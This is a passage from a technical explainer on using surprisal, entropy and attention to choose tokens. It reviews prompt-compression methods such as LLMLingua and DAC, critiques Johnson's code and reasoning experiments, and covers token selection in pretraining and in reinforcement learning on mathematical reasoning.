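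Selective Context, which used the same small model, did worse at 157 tokens than a prompt with no examples, so fragments of a worked solution can apparently reduce accuracy. The rules about where to delete account for much of the difference between Selective Context and LLMLingua. LLMLingua's accuracy at about 450 tokens fell from 79.08% to 73.62% without separate budgets, to 72.93% when all tokens were scored in one pass, and to 72.78% when the worked examples were chosen at random. A single uncompressed example gave higher accuracy than any of these variants.

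Jiang and colleagues also asked models to restore the deleted text. GPT-4 recovered all nine steps of one compressed solution, while GPT-3.5 had difficulty. When GPT-2 had chosen the deletions, GPT-4 recovered only seven steps and made some calculation errors. So whether a deleted token can be restored depends on which model is restoring it and on what else is missing.

### Letting the question decide

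A prompt can also contain documents that have nothing to do with the question. For such prompts, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LongLLMLingua*, changed what the small model scores. In terms of surprisal, their score for a token is:

score = surprisal without the question − surprisal with the question in front

If the question is "Is batch 7KX92Q part of the recall?", putting it before the label lowers the surprisal of the batch number on the label from 31 bits to nearly zero. A method that then deleted predictable tokens would remove the number. LongLLMLingua keeps the number because the question lowers its surprisal so much.

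The score works less well for a question about the dose. "How many tablets should I take a day?" makes the words "tablets" and "day" on the label easier to predict, but not the "3". The score can therefore identify the right sentence without identifying the token that answers the question.

LongLLMLingua also uses the question to choose documents. It ranks each document by how probable the question is when it follows that document, then keeps the highest-ranked ones and allows them more tokens. Ranking documents by how probable they are when they follow the question did much worse, because most of a document's surprisal is unrelated to any one question.

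Jiang and colleagues tested this with questions from NaturalQuestions. Each question came with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The compressed prompts had about half as many tokens as the originals. Each range covers five different positions in the list for the document with the answer.

| Prompt | Correct, % |
|---|---|
| All 20 documents, uncompressed | 54.1 to 75.7 |
| No documents | 56.1 |
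| LLMLingua | 37.1 to 42.3 |
| LongLLMLingua | 70.5 to 77.2 |
| LongLLMLingua, ignoring the question when scoring tokens | 68.4 to 75.8 |
| LongLLMLingua, ignoring the question when choosing documents | 39.7 to 42.1 |

LLMLingua's prompts gave worse results than prompts with no documents. It selects documents with high perplexity, which can be irrelevant to the question. Choosing documents by their relevance to the question added 30 to 35 points, while the new token score added only 1 to 2. The experiment is strong evidence against using surprisal to choose documents, but the choice of individual tokens mattered little once the prompt included the right document.

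Deletion also damaged names. In one example, compression turned "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" into "Wilhelmgen", which the model then copied into its answer. LongLLMLingua repairs such fragments in the answer by looking them up in the original prompt. Adding this repair to plain LLMLingua raised its accuracy by 2 to 6 points, so in some of its errors the model had found the right answer but copied a damaged version of it.

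### A classifier and an attention score

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) dropped surprisal in *LLMLingua-2* because a left-to-right model can't use the text after a token to determine whether the token is needed, and because surprisal wasn't designed to select tokens for a prompt.

LLMLingua-2 used GPT-4 to shorten transcripts of council meetings by deleting words, then trained a small classifier to predict which words GPT-4 would keep. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each word and gives the word a probability of being kept. To compress a prompt, the method keeps the words with the highest probabilities, up to the target length.

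This still partly tests whether the original can be restored. GPT-4 was instructed to shorten the text so that it could reconstruct the original as closely as possible, and the instructions didn't include any question. One transcript in the paper lists three resolutions for a council to adopt. GPT-4's version still mentions "three resolutions" but leaves out the first, to join the Victory Pace program. A reader can tell that a resolution is missing but can't work out what it was.

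On questions about held-out meeting transcripts, GPT-3.5 scored 86.9% with LLMLingua-2, 67.5% with LLMLingua, 66.3% with Selective Context and 87.8% with the full text. LLMLingua-2 used the fewest tokens of the three methods, but it had the advantage of training on transcripts of the same kind. On GSM8K, at about 450 tokens, LLMLingua and LLMLingua-2 both scored 79.08%.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DAC*, returned to surprisal but combined it with attention. They add up how heavily the model draws on each token when it processes the text, and average the totals over all parts of the model:

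score = 0.2 × surprisal + 0.8 × total attention

In 200 passages from a set of questions about stories, the correlation between how hard a token was to predict and how much total attention it received was only 0.095. Tokens that the model drew on heavily were often easy to predict. Deleting these tokens did more harm than deleting tokens at random, even though 90% of the text remained. Total attention is an imperfect measure of importance, because early tokens can receive attention from more later tokens.

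DAC also deletes tokens in several rounds, recalculating surprisal after each one, and avoids deleting neighbouring tokens in the same round. Zhao and colleagues found that the tokens whose surprisal changed most during compression usually came just after a deleted token. With half of the tokens kept, DAC scored 32.81 on questions about single documents, compared with 28.16 without attention and 29.84 without recalculation. Zhao and colleagues had chosen the 0.8 weight using the same group of tasks, which may exaggerate the benefit of attention there.

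In the main comparison, Qwen2 7B answered from prompts with half of the tokens deleted. LongBench is a collection of tasks with long texts, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Method | Basis for deletion | LongBench | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Context | Surprisal | 33.50 | 61.33 | 50.07 |
| LLMLingua | Surprisal with budgets | 33.73 | 72.86 | 54.98 |
| LLMLingua-2 | Classifier | 36.43 | 67.85 | 47.74 |
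| DAC | Surprisal and attention | 37.76 | 74.37 | 54.31 |
| Full prompt | | 46.94 | 75.21 | 60.70 |

Abandoning surprisal helped on long documents, but LLMLingua-2 did worse than LLMLingua on both sets of reasoning tasks. Its classifier was trained on council meetings and may be poor at identifying what matters in a worked solution. Every method lost at least 9 points on LongBench. The worst result was on TREC, where the model follows examples to sort questions into categories. Accuracy there fell from 78% to between 29% and 50%. Surprisal-based methods may have deleted the category labels, which recur in the examples and so may be easy to predict, but accuracy also fell to 35% with LLMLingua-2, which doesn't use surprisal.

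Some texts lose essential information when even a few tokens are deleted. In *Lossless Token Sequence Compression via Meta-Tokens*, Harvill, Fan and colleagues (2025) wrote out tree diagrams as text, using brackets or indentation to show which items belong under which. A closing bracket is often predictable, but deleting it changes the tree that the text describes. They had a small fine-tuned model list everything directly under a given item. In the bracket format, the model was right 99.9% of the time with the full text, but only 44.3% of the time after LLMLingua-2 had deleted 5.4% of the tokens.

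Harvill and colleagues also tried removing repetition without losing information. Their method replaces a repeated sequence of tokens with a single new token and puts a dictionary at the start of the prompt. A three-token sequence that occurs three times normally takes up nine tokens. With the new method it takes seven, four for the dictionary entry and three for the replacements. The method shortened the bracketed trees by 21.4%, and the model was still right 99.1% of the time. The comparison favours this method, because the model had been trained on texts in the dictionary format and not on texts with deletions. The result still shows that a compressor can safely remove repetition if the model has a way to undo the compression.

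### Johnson's experiments on code and reasoning

Johnson used the argument about "The farmer has 15 apples" to explain an apparent difference between tasks. Performance on writing code seemed to hold up as long as at least 60% of the prompt's tokens remained, while performance on step-by-step reasoning seemed to decline gradually as more tokens were deleted. Johnson proposed that programming keywords, unlike the numbers in word problems, are hard for a language model to predict, so compression keeps them.

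Code prompts are often shorter than reasoning prompts, which could also explain the difference. Johnson therefore compared about 600 trials with prompts of similar lengths:

| Share of tokens kept | Quality, code | Quality, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.701 | 0.100 |
| 40% | 0.740 | 0.350 |
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.883 |
| 60% | 0.993 | 1.000 |

Code scores much higher than reasoning when most of the prompt is deleted, but the two scores are equal when 60% of the tokens are kept. At 70%, the reasoning score drops back to 0.883. More text should not make the problems harder, so the drop is probably noise.

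Johnson then ran 1,800 trials on MBPP, a collection of simple Python problems described in ordinary language. A trial passed if the model's code passed the problem's tests.

| Share of prompt kept | Passed, of 300 | Pass rate | Relative to full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 164 | 54.7% | 100% |
| 70% | 128 | 42.7% | 78% |
| 60% | 97 | 32.3% | 59% |
| 50% | 70 | 23.3% | 43% |
| 40% | 34 | 11.3% | 21% |
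| 30% | 11 | 3.7% | 7% |

These results are evidence against a threshold at 60%, although Johnson takes them as confirmation of one. If code were safe down to 60%, the pass rate would stay near 54.7% until that point, but two in five of the successes are lost by then. A later paper in the same series, *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026), puts the threshold for code lower, at 55%.

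Johnson proposes a system that identifies the type of task and stops compressing when a small model predicts too large a loss of quality. On 220 artificial prompts, it preserved 95.6% of quality and saved 21.8% of the tokens. Always keeping 70% of the tokens preserved 92.0% of quality and saved 31.4%. Because the system deleted fewer tokens, the comparison doesn't show that it was better at choosing which tokens to delete.

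### One token in each average

Johnson tested the explanation itself by measuring the perplexity of 723 tokens. Python keywords such as "def" and "return" had an average perplexity of 928,636, which is 79 times the average for content words. This difference could easily be chance, as could the gap between numbers and content words. The keywords' standard deviation is 6,108,486, so the difference is only about one standard error.

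A standard deviation that large reveals how the total is distributed. For n tokens with mean m and standard deviation s, divide each token's perplexity by the total for the group to get its share. Then:

sum of squared shares = [(n − 1)s² + nm²] / (nm)²

For the 46 keywords this is 0.94. If the largest share is p, the sum must lie between p² and p² + (1 − p)², so p has to be about 0.97. A single keyword therefore accounts for about 97% of the keywords' total perplexity. The same calculation for the other two groups gives:

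| Category | Tokens | Mean perplexity | Share from the top token | Mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python keywords | 46 | 928,636 | about 97% | below 30,000 |
| Content words | 105 | 11,697 | about 90% | about 1,200 |
| Numbers | 54 | 9,195 | about 87% | about 1,200 |

Without the top token in each group, numbers and content words have almost the same average perplexity. The keywords' average is still higher, but these averages may also depend on a few extreme tokens. The top keyword has a perplexity of about 41 million, or 25 bits of surprisal. If Johnson had averaged surprisals instead, that token would have added only about half a bit to the keywords' average.

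Johnson also reports a mean perplexity of 143,768 for kept tokens and 2.03 for deleted tokens, a ratio of about 71,000. With a mean of 2.03, the deleted tokens can't include even one very surprising token. A cut-off on perplexity would produce exactly this pattern, in which case the ratio only describes the rule for choosing tokens. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing the share of numbers deleted with the share of other words deleted. The averages by category don't give these shares, and the six categories listed cover only 369 of the 723 tokens.

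### Where the function signatures went

In 488 further trials, Johnson tried to repair code prompts after deleting 50% to 70% of each prompt. In half of the trials, he added back the function's signature, the line that gives its name and inputs. This raised the pass rate from 5.3% (13 of 244) to 39.3% (96 of 244). Errors about undefined names fell from 86.1% of failures to 6.1%, and most remaining failures came from code that ran but gave wrong results.

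This large effect shows that signatures matter for passing the tests, but it contradicts the proposed mechanism. Johnson describes signatures as high-perplexity tokens that compressors tend to keep. If the compressor had kept them, adding them back would have changed little, and there would have been far fewer undefined names.

The added signature may also have supplied information that the original prompt never contained. Johnson describes MBPP prompts as plain-language descriptions, whereas prompts in HumanEval, another set of programming problems, begin with a signature. If the repair trials used MBPP, the model would have had to guess the function's name even from the full prompt. Adding the signature to uncompressed prompts too would have shown how much of the gain came from restoring what compression had deleted.

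It is also unclear which compressor produced these results. Johnson discusses whether they might be an artefact of LLMLingua-2, which implies that it was the main one. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer et al., 2026) explains that LLMLingua uses perplexity to decide which tokens to keep, while LLMLingua-2 uses a trained classifier. If LLMLingua-2 deleted the tokens, it didn't choose them directly by their perplexity.

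A follow-up, *Compression Method Matters* (Johnson, 2026), raises a third possibility. It shortened prompts by keeping only the first words. Its MBPP prompts begin with a general instruction and give the task afterwards. With 30% of the words kept, one example becomes "Write a Python function to solve", with no task. HumanEval prompts lose less of what matters because the signature comes first. Cutting off the end could also explain the near-total failure at 30% in the earlier trials. But at 60%, the same example would keep 12 of its 21 words and still lose the whole task, so this method would not easily explain a pass rate of 32.3%.

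The follow-up also found that a shorter prompt can lead to a much longer answer. When 30% of the prompt was kept, the DeepSeek model's answers became 56 times as long on MBPP and 5 times as long on HumanEval. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found in 2023 that answers tended to get shorter as LLMLingua compressed the prompt more. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested a range of models and reports that shortening the input raised the total cost by up to about 15% on average across five benchmarks, because the models wrote more. With deeper cuts, the cost rose to as much as 2.7 times the original and accuracy fell sharply. These results concern shortened inputs in general, so they don't show whether surprisal is a better or worse rule than others for choosing which tokens to delete.

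### The comparison still to be made

The best evidence that surprisal indicates importance is still from Selective Context, where deleting predictable text scored better than deleting text at random. That experiment used 2023 models and scores that reward similar wording. A later comparison by Zhao and colleagues used 2024 models, but the methods it compared differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of surprisal.

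Johnson planned to compare LLMLingua, LLMLingua-2, Selective Context and random deletion over 13,200 trials, but the paper gives predictions instead of results. The comparison would also test whole methods rather than isolate the effect of surprisal. A more direct test would delete numbers from one copy of each mathematical problem and equally predictable words, such as "of", from another. If current models failed much more often without the numbers, that would show that equally predictable tokens can differ in importance. Deleting equally important tokens with different surprisals would then show whether surprisal adds any information about which tokens a model can do without.

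## Uncertain tokens in training and reasoning

Uncertainty should be a better guide to which tokens matter in training than in prompt compression. A token matters in training if the model can learn something useful from it, and the model has little left to learn from a token it already predicts correctly with near certainty. In a prompt, a token matters if the answer depends on it, which can be true even when the token is easy to predict. Several training methods use uncertainty to select tokens, though few rely on surprisal alone.

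### Training on what a better model can predict

Pretraining normally gives every token equal weight. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) looked at how much a model learns from each one. They continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and tracked its loss on about 320,000 other tokens. The loss was low throughout for 51% of these tokens, fell clearly for 26%, rose for 12% and stayed high for 11%. Lin and colleagues think the tokens in the last group are probably unpredictable by nature.

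Training only on the tokens with the highest loss would favour random tokens. Suppose a web page explains that the derivative of sin x is cos x, and its author has the random username 7KX92Q. The username has by far the highest surprisal on the page, but the model could only memorize it.

Rho-1 avoids this by first training a second model, the reference model, on a small set of carefully chosen text. It then scores each token by the difference between two surprisals:

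excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

The three kinds of token on the page might get these scores:

| Token | Model in training | Reference model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of" in "derivative of" | 0.1 bits | 0.1 bits | 0 bits |
| "cos" | 5 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| "7KX92Q" | 31 bits | 31 bits | 0 bits |

On average, the subtraction cancels the text's entropy, which is the same for both models, and leaves only their divergences from the true probabilities:

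expected excess loss = divergence of the model in training − divergence of the reference model

Excess loss therefore estimates how many bits the model could still save by learning what the reference model knows.

In each batch, Rho-1 trains only on the tokens with the highest excess loss, the top 60% for TinyLlama and the top 70% for the larger Mistral 7B. The model still reads the other tokens as context. The table shows average accuracy on nine sets of mathematical and scientific questions after training on the same web pages.

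| Model | All tokens, % | Rho-1, % |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 21.6 | 38.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8 | 66.2 |

Much of this gain came from the reference model's training data, half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics, some of it written by GPT models. Rho-1 didn't train on this data directly, but the data influenced which tokens it trained on. Lin and colleagues also tried a reference model trained on the same web pages, using its loss and predictive entropy to filter out noisy tokens. This raised TinyLlama's average on six of the tests from 21.5% to 24.8%, compared with 44.1% using the curated reference model. So steering the training towards text like the reference data helps far more than the small improvement from removing noise.

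A later method, *ESLM* (2025), doesn't use a reference model because training one takes a lot of compute. It selects tokens by the model's own loss or predictive entropy. The paper reports more efficient pretraining, so this kind of selection can evidently work despite noise.

### Choosing whole documents

Developers can also use perplexity to choose training documents. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, trained a 125-million-parameter reference model on a random part of a corpus and used it to measure the perplexity of the remaining documents. They then trained a billion-parameter model on the half with the lowest perplexity, the middle half or the half with the highest. The table shows average scores on 33 question-answering tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100.

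| Documents kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

The best perplexity range depends on the corpus. High perplexity worked best on the Pile, which combines 22 sources and takes only 16% of its text from general web pages. The middle range worked best on Dolma, which is 81% web pages, but on the Pile it was slightly worse than no selection.

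The mix of sources probably explains part of this. In the Pile, keeping the high-perplexity half nearly doubled the share of two web sources and cut the shares of computer code and two collections of scientific papers by at least two-thirds, so the selection was largely between kinds of text. Training a larger model, with 3 billion parameters, on this half also raised its average score from 18.63 to 20.67, but lowered its score on symbolic problems from 4.88 to 2.91.

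Selecting documents also made the final models' own perplexity worse. On held-out text from the full Pile, the billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from 7.83 to 8.51 while its task scores improved, and the same happened with Dolma. This is expected, since the selected documents no longer represent the whole corpus. A developer who judged the selection by perplexity on the original mix would have rejected it in both cases.

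Some of the benefit may have little to do with prediction. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scored documents using only the average log frequency of their tokens and the spread of their frequencies, then discarded those farthest from the median. This removes pages of symbols, stray foreign text and lists of nouns without grammar. Models trained on the remaining text scored higher on average across 20 benchmarks than models trained on text filtered by perplexity. Scoring 6 billion tokens took a quarter of an hour, compared with 216 GPU hours for the perplexity filter. When each filter removed 10% of a sample, nearly half of the documents removed by perplexity were also outliers in average token frequency.

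### Forks in a line of reasoning

In reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, a model typically writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. A common method gives each solution a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward for this problem) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight solutions are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, whether it is a comma or part of the idea that solved the problem. Training therefore makes every token in a correct solution more probable and every token in a wrong one less probable.

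Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, used predictive entropy to find the tokens that should receive this credit. They first collected over a million tokens that Qwen3 8B generated while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Predictive entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions and above 0.672 nats at a fifth of them. For comparison, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% has an entropy of about 0.67 nats.

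Words such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since" had the highest average entropy. Word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas had the lowest. Halfway through a formula, the earlier text usually determines what comes next. At the end of a step, the model could often continue, check its work, consider a special case or try something else, and the first word of the next sentence often determines which. Wang and colleagues therefore call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens".

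One test of this varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random when it is higher. Lowering it at the high-entropy positions reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the other positions could turn the output into nonsense.

Wang and colleagues then trained three Qwen3 base models, using either all tokens or only the 20% with the highest predictive entropy in each batch. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks and the average length of the solutions.

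| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| 32 billion | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

The smallest model did about equally well either way, while the larger ones did better with the selected tokens. Training the 8-billion-parameter model only on the other 80% of tokens made it much worse. But selection also made the solutions longer, so some of the gain may come from the extra steps. Wang and colleagues tried only one model outside the Qwen family, Llama 3.1 8B. Selection helped there too, but they consider the result less convincing because accuracy was low with both methods.

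### A fork and a digit

Suppose museum tickets cost 7 euros for adults and 4 for children, and a group of 12 pays 63 euros. A model has to find the number of adults and writes:

"Let a be the number of adults. Then 7a + 4(12 − a) = 63, so 7a + 48 − 4a = 63, 3a = 15 and a = 5."

The first word is a fork because it determines which method the solution uses. "Let" leads to an equation, "Suppose" to imagining a group of 12 children and working out how much money is missing, and "Try" to guessing numbers. If the model gives these words probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the predictive entropy is 1.51 bits. If it gives "8" a probability of 0.998 and "5" a probability of 0.002 at the second digit of "48", the entropy there is only 0.02 bits.

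Suppose also that the model reaches the right answer 90% of the time after "Let", 80% after "Suppose" and 40% after "Try". After a correct "48" it succeeds 95% of the time. After "45" it usually continues to 3a = 18 and answers 6, but notices the mistake in 5% of cases. Writing V(x) for the success rate after token x and q(x) for the token's probability, the most that training could gain at one position is:

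possible gain = highest V(x) − Σ q(x) V(x)

For the fork, this is 0.90 − 0.765 = 0.135. For the digit, it is 0.002 × 0.90 = 0.0018.

| | "Let" | "8" |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 1.51 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Possible gain from training | 13.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Loss if the next most likely token replaces it | 10 points | 90 points |

The fork is important for learning because the model often chooses a worse opening and could learn to choose a better one. Eight attempts at the problem will probably include several openings, so the rewards can show which works best. This solution also fails if the digit is wrong, but the model already gets the digit right 998 times out of 1,000. Training therefore has little to improve there, and eight attempts would rarely include a wrong digit.

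Real solutions show a similar difference. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measured how the probabilities of tokens in 400 solutions changed when the model was also given a reference solution, either correct or incorrect. When the reference was incorrect, the probability of "2" hardly changed in 142,878 places and rose clearly in only 1,079. Words such as "The", "But", "So" and "Let" were among the tokens that most often became clearly more probable.

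An experiment in *EP-GRPO* (2026) seems to suggest that uncertain tokens matter more for the answer too. Randomly replacing the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each solution reduced accuracy over 3.5 times as much as replacing the 5% with the lowest. *EP-GRPO* attributes the difference to the model often being able to repair a damaged low-entropy token from the surrounding steps. Many low-entropy tokens are word endings, which are easy to restore, so the average is weak evidence of what happens when the replaced token is a digit that every later step depends on. In the museum example, the loss of 90 points would shrink if the model routinely checked its answer, since six adults and six children would pay 66 euros.

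Small risks add up, as with the blanks on the medical form: if each of 200 digits has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 33%. Calculation is therefore worth training as long as the model is unreliable at it. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that models often improve at calculation first. Early in training, perplexity and entropy fell sharply on calculations and other routine steps. Later gains in accuracy came as the models used more varied planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach". The early phase was short or absent in stronger models, which could presumably already calculate reliably.

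### A random fifth does almost as well

If training on a fifth of the tokens works as well as training on all of them, the chosen tokens might be especially useful, or any fifth might be enough. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested these two explanations on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model.

| Tokens used in training | AIME, % | Average of four benchmarks, % |
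|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 | 34.4 |
| 20% with the highest predictive entropy | 1.8 | 34.4 |
| Random 20% | 8.1 | 33.7 |

Training on only high-entropy tokens again matched training on all tokens on average, but training on a random fifth of tokens came within a point of both. A random fifth includes about a fifth of the high-entropy tokens, which may be enough to estimate the right update. So the match at this model size is weak evidence that entropy is a good way to pick useful tokens. The failure of training without high-entropy tokens and the gains in the two larger models, which this comparison doesn't cover, are better evidence.

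Li and colleagues got a better result from a different quantity, attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the earlier text. It correlated only weakly with predictive entropy (−0.19). They kept all tokens in training but gave more weight at first to those with concentrated attention and later to those with widely spread attention. This raised the average to as much as 37.4%.

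Many uncertain tokens have no effect on the result. A model may be evenly split between "so" and "thus", which gives an entropy of one bit, but if both lead to the same next step, there is nothing to gain from choosing one over the other. Wang, Xu and colleagues identified planning phrases by finding wording that recurs across many solutions. Most tokens in these phrases had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were in planning phrases. Giving planning phrases extra credit raised a small Qwen model's AIME score from 24.9% to 31.0%, but results with Llama were mixed.

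Studies also disagree about which tokens are the most uncertain. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) found mainly words such as "so", "but", "let" and "if". *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that the top 1% of tokens by entropy are mostly terms like "sqrt" and "times" or line breaks, while "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" are common among the tokens that the model gave the lowest probability. The models and cut-offs differ, so a list of typical uncertain tokens from one model may not fit another.

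Using one cut-off for a whole batch can miss real decisions, because some solutions have much lower entropy than others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, point out that as few as 4.34% of the tokens in a low-entropy solution may then count as uncertain. They set a separate cut-off for each solution and train on every token, but allow larger changes at the uncertain ones. In their experiments, performance fell when they left out all the low-entropy tokens, which they believe carry much of a model's factual knowledge.

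Averaging entropy over all tokens is even less informative. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) splits the average into a part from correct solutions and a part from wrong ones. Suppose correct solutions average 0.2 nats per token and wrong ones 0.5. If the share of correct solutions rises from 50% to 80%, the overall average falls from 0.35 to 0.26 nats, although the average for each kind is unchanged. A fall in average entropy can therefore mean that the model makes fewer mistakes, or that it has stopped using some methods that work.

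### Confident mistakes

Predictive entropy can't detect when a model is certain and wrong. Suppose the model in the museum example gave "5" a probability of 0.998 and "8" a probability of 0.002. The entropy would still be 0.02 bits, but the possible gain would be 90 points instead of 0.2. Reinforcement learning would be slow to correct this, because nearly every attempt would contain the same mistake, leaving few successes to learn from.

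A second model can reveal such mistakes. In distillation, a smaller "student" model writes solutions, and a stronger "teacher" model supplies its own probabilities at every position. In *TIP*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) looked for positions where the student had low predictive entropy but its probabilities diverged strongly from the teacher's. Training on these positions alone, fewer than 10% of all tokens, worked nearly as well as training on every token.

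Entropy was still useful. When Xu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 student on half of the tokens, favouring uncertain ones, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 76.7% with all tokens to 78.6%. To catch both kinds of token, they scale entropy and divergence to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

score = 1 − (1 − entropy) × (1 − divergence)

A token scores close to zero only if the student is confident and the teacher agrees. In the museum example, a "5" written with 99.8% confidence would get a high score from any teacher that can multiply 12 by 4. Like excess loss in Rho-1, the divergence is only as reliable as the second model. If the teacher also predicts 45, the score stays near zero and the student's mistake remains.
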